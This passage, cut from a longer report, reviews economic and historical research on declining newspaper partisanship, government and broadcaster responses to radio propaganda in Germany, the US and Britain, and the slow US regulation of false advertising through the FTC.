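C is the number of additional people who will buy the paper if it contains the story, a is the advertising revenue per reader, and c is the cost of printing a copy. The story's help to the party is θ, which is negative if the story hurts the party, and r is the value to the owner of each unit of that help, in money or personal satisfaction. Suppose a story that hurts the party would cost a publisher $60 in lost printing contracts, so rθ is −60, and each additional reader brings in one cent more than the copy costs. The publisher suppresses the story if it would attract 2,000 additional readers and earn $20, but prints it if it would attract 10,000 and earn $100.

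The model assumes that the political reward stays the same as the audience grows. But a party might pay more to influence a larger paper, in which case the argument works only if advertising income grows faster than the party's offers. The model also assumes that readers will pay for news that embarrasses their own side.

A related argument is that partisan papers lose business in evenly divided cities. A Republican paper there gives up many Democratic readers, and a department store that wants to reach everyone has to advertise elsewhere. A partisan paper loses less where most readers share its politics, or where they enjoy partisan news so much that they would abandon a neutral paper.

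The evidence supports part of this account. Independent papers had a larger share of circulation in larger cities, and their share grew more where population grew faster. But Gentzkow and colleagues calculate that population growth accounts for only about a third of the increase in that share between 1870 and 1920. They attribute much of the rest to cheaper production and higher advertising revenue, whose effects they could not separate.

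*Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova 2011) tested the role of advertising more directly. In the 1880s, places with higher advertising revenues were more likely to have independent papers, and new papers there were more likely to start as independents. In a 2009 version, before the study was published, Petrova estimated that rising advertising rates explained 32 percent of the growth in independent papers between 1881 and 1886.

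Independent papers might have charged advertisers more for other reasons, so she also used Massachusetts towns' rules on billboards and handbills, which affected the demand for newspaper advertising. In these estimates, higher advertising profitability also made papers more likely to be independent, but the effect was too large to take literally. A rise of one standard deviation in profitability increased a paper's chance of being independent by at least 44 percentage points, compared with 2 to 6 points in her national estimates.

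Other details in the 2009 version fit the economic account less well. Independent weeklies had smaller circulations than party weeklies, so they had not gained a larger audience by dropping their party affiliation. Papers switched from independence to a party almost as often (259 times) as from a party to independence (280 times). Independents were also rarer in county seats than in other towns in the same county, even though county seats were larger and had higher advertising rates. Officials in county seats also had more printing contracts to give out.

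Patronage from the party in power does not seem to have been decisive in keeping the press partisan. *Do Newspapers Serve the State?* compares states before and after control of the government changed hands between 1869 and 1928. Democratic papers did not gain readers when Democrats took over, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 2 percentage points in their share of circulation at the time of the change. The exception was the South, where the Democratic share rose by about 10 points as Republican governments lost power after the Civil War. The region's economy was too weak to support many papers without help.

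In most states, then, patronage mainly rewarded papers that already had partisan readers. This supports the view that the market limited what politicians could buy. The loss of subsidies cannot by itself explain why partisanship declined, because readers had wanted partisan papers too.

### Measuring what papers did

A newspaper's declared affiliation is a good guide to its political coverage only when it names a party, and by the 1930s more than half of American newspapers called themselves some kind of independent. Hirano and Snyder (2024), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, therefore measured how newspapers behaved. They classified each one as Republican or Democratic from its behavior and declarations before 1920, and kept that label even if the newspaper later called itself independent. They then searched its pages from the next several decades.

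Their main measure compares how much attention a newspaper gave to each party. For every newspaper and year, they counted the pages that mentioned each party in neutral terms, meaning its conventions, committees, primaries or rallies. They also counted phrases that celebrated a party's victories or accused the other side of being run by a "boss" or "machine." On the neutral terms, a Republican newspaper with 60 pages on Republican events and 40 on Democratic ones has a Republican share of 0.60. If a Democratic newspaper in the same state has a share of 0.34, the partisan gap is 0.26. Comparing newspapers within a state matters because Republican primaries are bigger news for everyone in a state that Republicans usually win.

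The average gap within states fell from 0.26 in 1884–1890 to 0.15 in 1914–1920, and reached zero only in 1974–1980. More than half of the decline came after 1920, when most city dailies already called themselves independent. Judged by newspapers' conduct instead of their labels, the change was complete about 60 years later. The gap shrank gradually, with no sharp break that would suggest a single election or invention as the cause. It did not increase significantly between 1980 and 2018, although Congress became much more polarized.

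Differences in tone disappeared sooner. By the 1930s, Republican and Democratic papers no longer differed much in their accusations of corruption and waste. In 1937 they still used different names for President Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add Supreme Court justices, which opponents called "court packing," but by 1949 they described national health insurance in nearly identical terms. This fits the Teapot Dome coverage, in which Republican papers wrote neutrally about the stories they printed but omitted others.

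The two sets of dates are compatible because they come from different measures. Hirano and Snyder followed papers that started out affiliated with a party and survived for decades, nearly all outside the South. They left out papers that were independent from the start, which took a growing share of readers, so the public's exposure to partisan news probably fell faster than the partisanship of the old party papers.

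The economic explanation accounts less well for the later decline. Hirano and Snyder found that county population (a rough substitute for the size of the advertising market), the local balance between the parties, and the stability of the vote each explained little of it. Together with the total amount of political coverage, these factors explained a noticeable part of the change but left most of it unexplained. Papers did not become less partisan where radio ownership grew faster in the 1930s, or where television spread faster in the 1950s. Better data on advertising might strengthen the economic case, since population is a poor measure of what advertisers in a particular town would pay.

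### Did professional norms come first?

Reporters developed shared working habits before they had a code of ethics. Interviewing was almost unknown in 1865 and common by 1900. Editors also used the trade press to debate their duties. *The Problems of Journalism* (Rodgers, 2017) catalogs press criticism in the magazine *Editor & Publisher* from 1901 to 1923. The magazine's managing editor claimed in 1916 that the trade press had done more than anything else to standardize journalism. The publisher Joseph Pulitzer endowed a journalism school at Columbia University in 1904, but it took most of a decade to open.

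The American Society of Newspaper Editors, founded in 1922, adopted its Canons of Journalism at its first convention in 1923. The code required news reports to be "free from opinion or bias of any kind." It also condemned partisanship in news columns as "subversive of a fundamental principle of the profession," according to the text reprinted in Yarmouth Schools' *Student Publications*.

Schudson dates objectivity as an explicit moral rule to the 1920s. Adolph Ochs promised impartial news when he took over *The New York Times* in 1896, but in the same statement he committed the paper to sound money and low taxes. He also marched in a parade for a breakaway Democratic ticket that year. After the First World War, reporters wanted to distinguish themselves from the press agents and government propagandists who supplied much of their material. Editors also needed clear rules for larger staffs.

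He doubts that profit explains the norm. The strongly partisan papers of Pulitzer and William Randolph Hearst were among the best-selling of the 1890s, and readership was growing so fast that many styles of journalism could make money. Even if neutrality was profitable, publishers could have practiced it without making it a moral duty. He also rejects the theory that the telegraph forced reporters to write neutrally. In Wisconsin, the share of campaign coverage sent by telegraph rose from zero in 1852 to nearly half in 1880, but measured bias did not decline.

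Schudson gives more weight to political reform. Parties had printed their own ballots, and many newspapers published their party's list of candidates under the masthead before an election. By 1896 most states had switched to official ballots that listed every party's candidates. Civil service reform also left parties with fewer jobs to give supporters. Voting became a choice among candidates, and information about both sides could help readers make it. This explanation is plausible, but Schudson doesn't compare newspapers in states that adopted the reforms early with those in states that adopted them late.

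Partisanship was already declining before the 1923 code, so the code cannot have started the decline, though it may have contributed to it later. A rule against open bias would help explain why hostile language disappeared before unequal coverage did. No one has compared papers whose editors accepted the code with similar papers whose editors did not, so its effect is unknown.

Independence from a party did not guarantee honesty. In a libel suit described in Time's *Death in Denver*, lawyers for a rival paper promised to prove that Frederick Bonfils, publisher of the *Denver Post*, had taken $250,000 to keep quiet about Teapot Dome. Bonfils died before the case was settled. Joseph Cannon, a former Republican Speaker of the House, argued in 1927 that party papers had at least reported what Congress did, while independent reporters preferred to describe a congressman's whiskers.

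### The four dates for the partisan press

Party newspapers harmed readers by slanting or withholding news to help their parties. The main defense was the independent newspaper, which gave readers another source without silencing the party press.

| Date | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reach date | About 1870 | Large US cities have one daily paper in circulation for every five residents |
| Alarm date | About 1884 | Reformers criticize party loyalty, and prominent Republican papers abandon their party's presidential candidate |
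| Response date | 1923 | The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopts its code |
| Effect date | 1914–1920 | The partisan gap in coverage has fallen from 0.26 to 0.15 |

The adaptation lag is about 45 to 50 years, or more than a century if the defense had to eliminate the gap. Both figures could be too low, because the circulation data for these cities begin in 1870 and newspapers may have reached a large share of the public earlier. The alarm date is also uncertain, because the reformers criticized parties more than newspapers.

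An Ohio law of 1876 could count as an earlier response. It required officials to divide certain printing contracts between a Republican and a Democratic paper, which kept the governing party from giving all the work to papers that supported it. But independent papers got none of this work, so newspapers still had a financial reason to belong to a party.

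## How did governments and broadcasters respond to radio propaganda?

Anyone who could afford a press could start a newspaper, but a radio station also needed a frequency. Stations that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so governments licensed transmitters almost from the start. Licensing let governments control who could broadcast, and they used that control in different ways. Germany put its stations under state supervision. The United States licensed hundreds of private owners and left most programming decisions to them, while Britain gave one organization a monopoly.

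### Germany: political radio before and after 1933

German officials began to worry about political radio when very few people could hear it. In the election campaign of May 1924, when the country had 16,000 registered listeners, the agency that produced political news for the stations gave five parties 15 minutes each. By the next election, that December, the number had passed 460,000, and no candidate received any time. The state took a majority stake in the agency and required its editors to follow the government's position. A 1926 ban on political content kept German radio out of the 1928 election campaign.

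The government abandoned this policy in 1929, when the Nazis and other nationalists organized a referendum against Germany's reparations under the Treaty of Versailles. Ministers argued against the proposal on the radio, and from then on stations carried more and more pro-government news and speeches. The Nazis stayed almost entirely off the air. They made three appearances in the campaign of July 1932, compared with 16 for the government, and none in the campaign that November. Adolf Hitler, who had never had access to the radio, became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

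Adena and colleagues estimated how these changes affected the Nazi vote in more than 900 districts. They first estimated the share of households with a radio in each district, using the link between predicted signals and actual subscriptions. They didn't rely on signal strength alone because a stronger signal brings in more listeners only within a certain range. They then compared changes in the Nazi vote across districts, holding constant region, population, religion, occupations, unemployment and earlier voting.

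In September 1930, each additional percentage point of predicted radio subscriptions reduced the Nazis' gain by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted rate of 18.76 percent, so radio reduced the Nazis' vote share by 4.1 points, from about 22.3 percent to 18.2 percent. In March 1933, each point of subscriptions added 0.128 points to their gain. The average predicted rate was then 22.83 percent, so radio contributed 2.9 points to the 43.9 percent they won.

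Both totals extrapolate from a comparison of districts with more and fewer radios to a Germany with no radios, which nobody observed. Much of Germany is too flat for hills to create large differences in reception, so the study relies partly on distance from transmitters. Places near a transmitter may differ in other ways. The best answer to this objection is the reversal between 1930 and 1933, which remains when the economists hold signals fixed and let only the content of the broadcasts change.

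Adena and colleagues estimated a persuasion rate of 36.8 percent for the government's message in 1930 and 9.8 percent for the Nazis' in March 1933, assuming that four voters listened on each subscription. The government's message was easier to follow because it asked people only to avoid voting for an extremist party, which they could do by choosing any moderate party or staying home. The Nazis also had only five weeks, and they aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned radios.

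The economists conclude that restrictions on extremist speech can help the media protect a young democracy. The election results are not a direct test of this, because the government and the Nazis never had equal access to the radio. The 4.1 points could be due to the government's arguments, the lack of a reply, or both.

Once the Nazis had consolidated power, elections no longer measured their support, so the study instead uses antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and deportations of Jews before 1942, which often followed denunciations by neighbors. On average, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger raised deportations by 21 percent and letters by 22 percent. In cities where residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350, the effect was about three to four times as large. In cities that had a Jewish community then but no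 such attack, a stronger signal reduced deportations by 28 percent and letters by 45 percent.

Votes for a far-right party in 1924 also predicted where propaganda worked best. It was therefore strongest where it confirmed what people already believed, and those places most needed a defense. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who knew the broadcasts were false came to think worse of the regime, and that some may have hidden Jews. Radio reception had no clear effect on the November 1938 attacks on synagogues, which the party itself organized.

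Supervision of radio also outlasted the governments that had introduced it. In the second half of 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen's government put the regional broadcasting companies under the interior ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour." Hitler's government inherited these controls a few months later. Tworek calls for "democracy-proof" media law because of this danger. Papen is an awkward example because he had little interest in protecting the republic, but he extended powers that more democratic officials had created.

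### The United States: licensed stations and Father Coughlin

Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, after stations had switched frequencies and increased their power as they pleased. The act created a commission to license stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity." It also forbade the commission to censor programs. If a station let one candidate for office use its airtime, it had to offer rivals the same opportunity. The Communications Act of 1934 kept these rules and gave the work to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

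The ban on censorship kept the commission from stopping a program in advance, but the commission could still refuse to renew the license of the station that had aired it. It did this in 1931 to Robert Shuler, a preacher who used his church's station in Los Angeles to attack Catholics, Jews and city officials. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from near Detroit, was harder to stop because he bought time on other people's stations and had no license of his own to lose.

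Coughlin began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics when the Great Depression began. CBS carried him from 1930 but dropped him a year later, after he refused to moderate his attacks on the financial elite. He then built his own network, which had 33 stations by 1936. In a 1938 Gallup poll, 27.5 percent of Americans recalled listening to him regularly before the 1936 election, which suggests an audience of more than 30 million. He had praised President Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 under the slogan "Roosevelt or Ruin." By 1936 he was calling Roosevelt a liar controlled by bankers and communists, and he helped found the Union Party to run against him.

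Wang (2020), in *Technology, Media, and Political Change*, estimated Coughlin's effect by comparing counties whose reception differed because of hills in the signal's path. The main estimates leave out the South, where Coughlin had no stations. A signal one standard deviation stronger reduced Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 percentage points, 2 of which went to the Republican candidate. In heavily Catholic counties, Roosevelt lost 3.4 points, and more of his lost share went to other parties, probably the Union Party.

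Of the 33 stations, 25 had already carried Coughlin in 1933, when he still supported Roosevelt, so he is unlikely to have chosen most of them because Roosevelt was unpopular there. Wang also found that signals from network stations that did not carry Coughlin had no significant effect on Roosevelt's vote, which makes it unlikely that the estimate simply reflects access to radio.

In the American Economic Association interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28 percent. Like the rate for German radio in 1930, it measures votes against a candidate, which are easier to win than votes for one. The broadcasters had less effect in counties where more people could read.

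The estimated loss to Roosevelt grew to 3 points in 1940 and 3.4 points in 1944, although Coughlin had left the air in the spring of 1940, before either election. Coughlin had warned in his last years on the radio that Roosevelt wanted war, and the war in Europe and American entry in 1941 may have made that message more persuasive. Counties with good reception could also have been turning against Roosevelt for other reasons, but their votes between 1920 and 1932 show no such trend. The effect on Democratic candidates fell after Roosevelt's death in 1945 and had disappeared by 1972.

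By 1938 Coughlin's broadcasts were openly antisemitic. Cities where his signal was one standard deviation stronger in 1939 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization, in 1940. That is a large difference, because only about 6 percent of the cities in the comparison had one. Cities with stronger signals might always have had more Nazi sympathizers, but *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, the version of Wang's study published in 2021, found that signal strength did not predict where the Bund's predecessor had branches in 1934, before Coughlin's antisemitic campaign.

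### How Coughlin left the air

In November 1938 the Nazis organized Kristallnacht, a night of attacks on Jews and their property across Germany. Coughlin then told his listeners that Nazism was a defense against communism, which he blamed on Jews. Immediately after the broadcast, an announcer at WMCA, the New York station that carried him, said Coughlin had misstated facts. The station soon stopped carrying him, and about 2,000 of his supporters picketed its offices.

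Americans sent the FCC more than 1,600 letters about Coughlin over roughly ten years, most of them in 1938 and 1939. Some demanded that it silence him, and others that it force WMCA to put him back on the air. The FCC did neither. It replied that the law did not require stations to accept every program, and the 1934 act still barred it from censoring them. Radio's power was already in the news because the "War of the Worlds" broadcast had led to reports of mass panic a few weeks before Coughlin's speech.

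Broadcasters forced Coughlin off the air themselves. In 1939 their trade group, the National Association of Broadcasters, adopted a code that told members not to sell time to discuss controversial issues, except in election campaigns. Stations could still cover such issues in programs they controlled. The association represented just over half of the licensed AM stations, but almost no station would sell Coughlin time after the code took effect, and he left the air in 1940.

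Self-regulation worked quickly in this case partly because station owners wanted to avoid new federal rules and some advertisers were under pressure from customers. The head of one department store wrote to Roosevelt that boycott threats had stopped him from extending his contract with a Newark station that carried Coughlin. The code also let owners exclude Coughlin without judging whether a particular speech was false or hateful.

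The rule against selling airtime for controversy also kept labor unions from buying time for their own views, and the FCC did not reject such blanket refusals until 1945. The rule favored people whom stations would invite on for free, such as government officials.

Coughlin still had a weekly newspaper, *Social Justice*. In 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the federal government used the Espionage Act of 1917 to bar the paper from the mail. His church superiors told him to give up politics or the priesthood, and he went back to his parish. Taking him off the air stopped him from reaching new listeners but did not undo the effect of his earlier broadcasts. In 1944, counties where his 1939 signal had been one standard deviation stronger bought about 17 percent less in war bonds per person. Counter-speech was also available, including a 1939 book on his techniques from the Institute for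 Propaganda Analysis, but nobody has measured whether it changed his listeners' minds.

### The Fairness Doctrine and its repeal

The FCC took a more direct interest in political balance after the war. In 1949 it allowed stations to broadcast editorials, which it had discouraged since 1941, and set out what became known as the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and present contrasting views on them. Stations did not have to give each side equal time, and they could choose the speakers and format. The FCC later applied the doctrine to advertising by requiring stations that ran cigarette commercials to broadcast messages against smoking.

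In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in a case about a small Pennsylvania station that had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused to give Cook free time to reply. The justices reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than the available frequencies allowed, so the government could require license holders to share them. Newspapers had no comparable duty, because there was no technical limit on how many could be published.

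The doctrine encouraged opposing views instead of removing speech, but it could still discourage stations from covering politics. A station that aired a controversial program might have to find time for a reply and pay lawyers to answer complaints. It could avoid both by playing music instead. In the early 1960s, allies of President John F. Kennedy exploited this by organizing demands for free reply time from stations that carried right-wing programs, hoping that some would drop the programs.

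In 1987 Congress tried to write the fairness doctrine into law, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed the bill. The FCC abolished the doctrine later that year, concluding that Americans had enough sources of news and opinion to make it unnecessary. Conservative talk radio then grew rapidly. Repeal made one-sided programming easier, but other changes also helped. Music listeners had moved to FM, so AM stations needed other programming, and satellites had made it cheap to distribute one host's show nationally.

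*From the Pulpit to the Polls* (McRae, 2025), a working paper from Trinity College Dublin, examines Salem Communications, a Christian radio network that expanded after the repeal. Salem owned 18 stations in the contiguous United States in 1992, 34 in 1996 and 93 in 2004. In 1995 it announced that it would combine religious teaching with conservative political talk. Using the same method as the Coughlin study, McRae found that a signal one standard deviation stronger raised the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1992 and 1996 by about 0.8 percentage points, and by about 1.25 points in the counties with the most evangelical Protestants.

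The persuasion rate was about 3 percent, far below the estimate for Coughlin. Turnout did not change, so Salem seems to have changed how people voted instead of bringing new voters to the polls. Signals from two evangelical networks that emphasized elections less had no significant effect, which suggests that Salem's political programs were responsible.

Other tests are less reassuring. McRae applied the method to the 1980 and 1984 elections, well before the expansion, and found an "effect" of 0.65 points. That estimate was imprecise but nearly as large as the main result, so some of the counties may have been moving toward the Republicans for reasons unrelated to Salem. A separate comparison looked at counties where reception stayed stable but the programming changed in 1995. Its estimate was similar in size but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

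The study cannot show what the Fairness Doctrine had prevented, because the repeal applied to every county on the same day. Its comparison measures the influence of Salem's stations, not of the rule. McRae gives more weight to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which ended a national limit of 40 stations per owner. But Salem was still below that limit in 1996, so removing it cannot explain the first stage of Salem's growth. There is no good evidence on whether the doctrine reduced the harm from propaganda while it was in force.

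### Britain: a public monopoly

British officials had watched American stations interfere with one another and wanted to avoid the same problem. In 1922 the Post Office, which controlled wireless licenses, persuaded radio manufacturers to form a single company, the British Broadcasting Company. In 1923 a government committee advised that the state should keep control of broadcasting because it had so much potential power over public opinion. On January 1, 1927, the company became the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC), a public body under a royal charter.

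The BBC's design made it hard for a persuader to buy or capture an audience. Households with a radio paid an annual fee that funded the service, so the BBC did not need advertisers or sponsors. Coughlin could not have bought a weekly hour on it. A board of governors separated ministers from the staff who made programs. The BBC could not broadcast its own opinions on public policy, and until 1928 it had to avoid controversial subjects. John Reith, its first director-general, thought that broadcasting should educate the public as well as entertain it.

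The danger was that anyone who influenced the BBC influenced all domestic radio. During the General Strike of May 1926, most newspapers stopped printing and radio became the main source of news. Winston Churchill, then a minister, wanted the government to take over the BBC. Reith kept the company formally independent, partly by avoiding anything that might provoke the government. He let the prime minister speak on air but refused the leader of the opposition, and he delayed the Archbishop of Canterbury's appeal for a negotiated settlement until the strike was almost over.

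Informal government pressure on broadcasters was hard for listeners to detect. In 1935 the BBC planned talks by Oswald Mosley, the leader of the British fascists, and Harry Pollitt, the leader of the Communist Party, but canceled them after the Foreign Office objected. Keeping Mosley off the air may have protected some listeners, but the same system gave Churchill few chances to speak against government policy on India and Germany. Ministers also had formal power over broadcasts, and in 1988 the government ordered broadcasters not to air the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, and several other groups. Broadcasters hired actors to read the words instead, and the ban lasted until 1994.

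A national monopoly also could not keep out foreign broadcasts. In the 1930s, many British listeners turned to commercial stations in Luxembourg and France, especially on Sundays, when the BBC's programs were most solemn. After the war began, Germany broadcast propaganda in English, and its most famous speaker was William Joyce, known as "Lord Haw-Haw." BBC research in early 1940 found that about a sixth of adults regularly listened to German broadcasts. Unlike Germany, Britain did not prosecute people for listening to foreign stations. The BBC instead competed for listeners with news, entertainment and popular speakers, and Joyce's audience later declined.

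How much propaganda the BBC prevented is hard to measure. Nearly the whole country received the same service, so there are no comparable towns without it, and British fascism was weak for other reasons, including an electoral system that punishes small parties. The best argument for the BBC model may be its use elsewhere. After 1945, British occupation officials in northern Germany set up a similar public broadcaster. West Germany divided control of broadcasting among its states, and in 1961 its constitutional court stopped the federal government from creating a television channel under its own control. This addressed the weakness the Nazis had exploited, because no single ministry could take over all the stations.

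### The four dates for radio

The table uses a threshold of roughly a third of households for the reach date.

| Date | Germany | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach date | 1934 | About 1930 | About 1931 |
| Alarm date | 1924, when the interior minister warns of political influence on the masses | 1938, when Coughlin's speech on Kristallnacht causes an outcry | 1923, when a committee warns about power over public opinion |
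| Response date | 1926, ban on political content | 1939, broadcasters' code | 1927, BBC charter |
| Effect date | 1930, but lost in 1933 | 1940 at the earliest | No measured effect |

The American adaptation lag is about 10 years, counting from when 40 percent of families owned a radio to when Coughlin left the air. It would be longer if measured until his influence on voters faded. Congress passed the 1927 act earlier, but mainly to prevent signal interference, and it did not stop him.

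Britain has no lag to calculate, because the alarm was a precaution and nobody has shown that domestic radio was doing the harm officials feared. Germany's defense took effect four years before the reach date, making it the fastest of the three by this measure. But it lasted less than three years, and radio ownership nearly doubled between 1934 and 1938, when the Nazis controlled every station.

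## How long did it take to curb false and harmful advertising?

Advertising helped free American newspapers from political parties, but it also made them dependent on sellers, many of whom lied. Newspapers and magazines earned 78 cents per American from advertising in 1899 and more than $5 in 1919, as Hansen and Law report in *The Political Economy of "Truth-in-Advertising" Regulation During the Progressive Era* (2006). Prices rose in those years, but the amount of advertising also roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920.

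Buyers could once inspect most of what they bought. *The Federal Trade Commission and Its Relation to Advertising* (Davis, 1940) describes shoppers who carried magnifying glasses to count the threads in cloth. The law presumed that buyers knew as much as the seller, so it treated passing off a cart horse as a thoroughbred as fair dealing. That presumption made little sense once distant factories were selling pills whose contents customers could not examine.

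### Patent medicines and the 1906 drug law

Patent medicines were branded remedies sold without a prescription. Few had patents. They were among the most heavily advertised products of the period, although many came from very small firms. Some contained alcohol, opium or cocaine, and their makers promised to cure cancer and tuberculosis.

The Post Office was the first government agency to act. *The historic development of modern US advertising regulation* (Petty, 2015) describes how it brought criminal prosecutions over blatantly false advertisements at a time when courts were reluctant to call advertising dishonest. Customers who sued had little chance. *From Competitor to Consumer* (Tedlow, 1981) cites a woman who swallowed part of a wire nail in a loaf advertised as "100 per cent pure." She lost her case, partly because she could not prove that the baker knew about the nail or that she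 had bought the bread because of the advertisement.

In 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams began "The Great American Fraud," a series on patent medicines in *Collier's* magazine. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act the next year. The law made manufacturers list alcohol, opium, cocaine and several other drugs on the label, and it banned false statements there. But it did not cover advertisements, so companies could still make claims in newspapers that were illegal on labels.

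Even the rule for labels was narrow. In a 1911 case about tablets sold as a cancer cure, the Supreme Court held that the act banned false statements about what a medicine contained but not about whether it worked. Congress extended the ban to false claims of a cure in 1912, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, so the ban didn't cover sellers who believed in their own remedies.

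### Advertisers ask for a law

People in advertising had their own reasons to worry about false claims. *Printers' Ink*, the trade's most widely read journal, argued that one exposed liar made readers distrust everyone else's advertisements. But a publisher who turned liars away bore the whole cost. *Good Housekeeping* estimated that it lost more than a million dollars between 1912 and 1930 by refusing suspect advertisements. Trade associations seldom disciplined their members, because a false claim about medicine or furniture could be very profitable in the short term.

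In 1911, *Printers' Ink* hired a New York lawyer to write a model law for the states. The model made it a misdemeanor to publish an advertisement with any statement of fact that was "untrue, deceptive or misleading." Massachusetts passed a version in 1912, and by the end of 1917, 35 of the 48 states had one. Many legislatures weakened the text. Of the 41 states with a law by 1931, 17 had at first required prosecutors to prove intent to defraud, and 12 had exempted publishers from liability.

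The advertising industry did most of the enforcement itself. Local advertising clubs set up vigilance committees, which later became the Better Business Bureaus. They monitored advertisements, took complaints from customers and competitors, and threatened offenders with prosecution, but rarely carried out the threat. The Minneapolis bureau investigated 137 cases in 1917, three of which led to prosecution. Bureaus across the country handled 6,815 cases in the year ending in May 1921, and 51 went to court.

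Hansen and Law think prosecutions were rare because the threat was enough. Tedlow is more skeptical, citing legal scholarship that found the model law had almost no serious effect because of enforcement problems. The case counts fit both accounts, since they do not record how many advertisers changed their claims or how many false advertisements the bureaus missed.

Businesses often ask for regulation that hurts their competitors, so the industry's motives are open to question. Hansen and Law tested three possible motives. Firms may have wanted less advertising overall, so that they could compete less and charge more. If so, the laws should have reduced spending on advertising. Small local firms may have wanted to hold back national brands, in which case the laws should have shifted spending from magazines, where national brands advertised, to newspapers. Or honest advertisers may have wanted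 readers to believe them. In that case spending should have risen, because more credible advertisements would sell more goods and firms would buy more of them.

The two economists used census figures on advertising revenue in every state for six years between 1899 and 1929. Their equation is

y = α + βR + γX + T + S + ε

For each state and year, y is advertising revenue per person, adjusted for inflation. R is 1 if the state had a truth-in-advertising law and 0 if it did not, and β is the effect of a law. X stands for income, urbanization and manufacturing, T for changes that affected the whole country, and S for permanent differences between states. α is a constant, and ε is everything else.

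They found that a law raised advertising revenue by about 80 cents per person in 1967 dollars, or roughly 10 percent. Magazines' share of the total did not change. These results favor the third explanation. Publishers and advertising agents led the campaign for the laws, which also supports this explanation because they would have lost money if advertising had declined.

The evidence that the laws caused the increase is weaker. Hansen and Law repeated their analysis as if each state had passed its law five years earlier than it did. These imaginary laws had no statistically significant effect, which suggests that advertising was not already growing faster in those states. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one they attribute to the real laws. Higher spending is also an indirect measure of honesty. It may show that readers trusted advertisements more,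 but readers can trust dishonest advertisers.

### The Federal Trade Commission

State laws were hard to apply to a company that sold across state lines. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stop "unfair methods of competition" in interstate trade. The act did not mention advertising, but the commission soon began treating false claims as unfair to honest rivals and working with the advertising clubs. Hansen and Law estimate that advertising then grew by about $1.09 more per person in states that already had their own law, perhaps because local enforcement there was better organized.

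In 1922, the Supreme Court accepted the commission's reasoning in a case about a company that labeled underwear as wool when much of it was cotton. The practice was unfair competition because it took sales from makers of real wool underwear, so the ruling protected customers as a side effect of protecting competitors.

The weakness of this approach became clear in a 1931 case about the Raladam Company, which sold a weight-loss remedy made with thyroid extract and advertised it as safe. The justices accepted that people could not safely use the remedy without medical advice, but they overturned the order against the company because the commission had not shown that the advertisements hurt any competitor. As Davis explains, the commission now had to prove that a practice was unfair, that it was a method of competition and that stopping it served the public. If every seller of diet pills lied,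 there might be no honest competitor to injure, and the commission could do nothing for the customers.

Congress took seven years to close this gap. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an official in the Agriculture Department, backed a bill that would have given the department's drug regulators power over advertising as well as labels. Advertisers preferred the FTC, which lobbied hard to keep the work. In 1936 the House sided with the FTC by 190 to 70, according to an Agriculture Department adviser quoted by Tedlow. Several of the FTC's leaders, including Davis, had served in the House.

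The Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938 banned deceptive practices whether or not they harmed a competitor. For food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, it also counted an advertisement as deceptive if it failed to mention that the product could be dangerous in normal use. The Federal Trade Commission could ask a court to stop such advertisements before its own case ended. By May 1940 it had done so 23 times, mostly over medicines, and had won every time. The act also made the commission's orders to stop final after 60 days unless the company appealed, and breaking one could cost up to $5,000.

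In one year, the FTC also examined 220,760 newspaper and magazine advertisements and flagged about 12 percent for further investigation. Its staff read 1.4 million pages of radio scripts as well. Most cases ended with a stipulation, in which the advertiser admitted the facts and promised to stop. Between 1933 and April 1939, the commission accepted 3,379 stipulations and issued 1,218 formal orders.

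Davis, the commission's chairman, gave these figures in a speech to a trade association of medicine makers. They measure how busy the agency was, not whether the public saw fewer false claims. *The New York Times* wrote in August 1938 that advertisers seemed to be toning down their language, but Tedlow agrees with the historian Otis Pease that the act's general effect is hard to determine. Cases against determined companies could take many years. In the mid-1960s the commission ordered the maker of Geritol, an iron tonic advertised for "tired blood," to change its claims, and the two sides were still in court in 1974.

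These cases were slow partly because the commission had to prove that a claim was false. In 1971 it began requiring companies to hand over the evidence for their claims, and it came to treat a claim without a reasonable basis as deceptive in itself. A company that said its tires stopped faster needed tests to support the claim before the advertisement ran. Also in 1971, the industry created a national body to hear complaints about advertising.

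*Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?* (Sauer and Leffler, 1990) concludes that the program probably did. Like Hansen and Law, Sauer and Leffler inferred credibility from how businesses behaved, not from a count of false claims. They looked at how heavily firms advertised, which media they chose, how well new companies did and how the wealth of media firms changed. A research survey hosted by FindLaw contrasts their result with a less favorable 1986 study by Richard Higgins and Fred McChesney.

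Requiring evidence can also suppress claims that are true but hard to prove. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* cites cereal advertisements that promoted health benefits and, by its account, led competitors to spread useful knowledge about food. The foundation is a conservative think tank that favors lighter regulation, but its point about unequal risks is reasonable. A mistaken claim about cereal does much less damage than one about a cancer drug, so it makes sense to demand less evidence for the cereal claim. The FTC reduced its work on advertising during the 1980s, and Petty notes in *Supplanting Government Regulation with Competitor Lawsuits* that companies increasingly sued each other over false claims instead.

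### Cigarettes and free airtime

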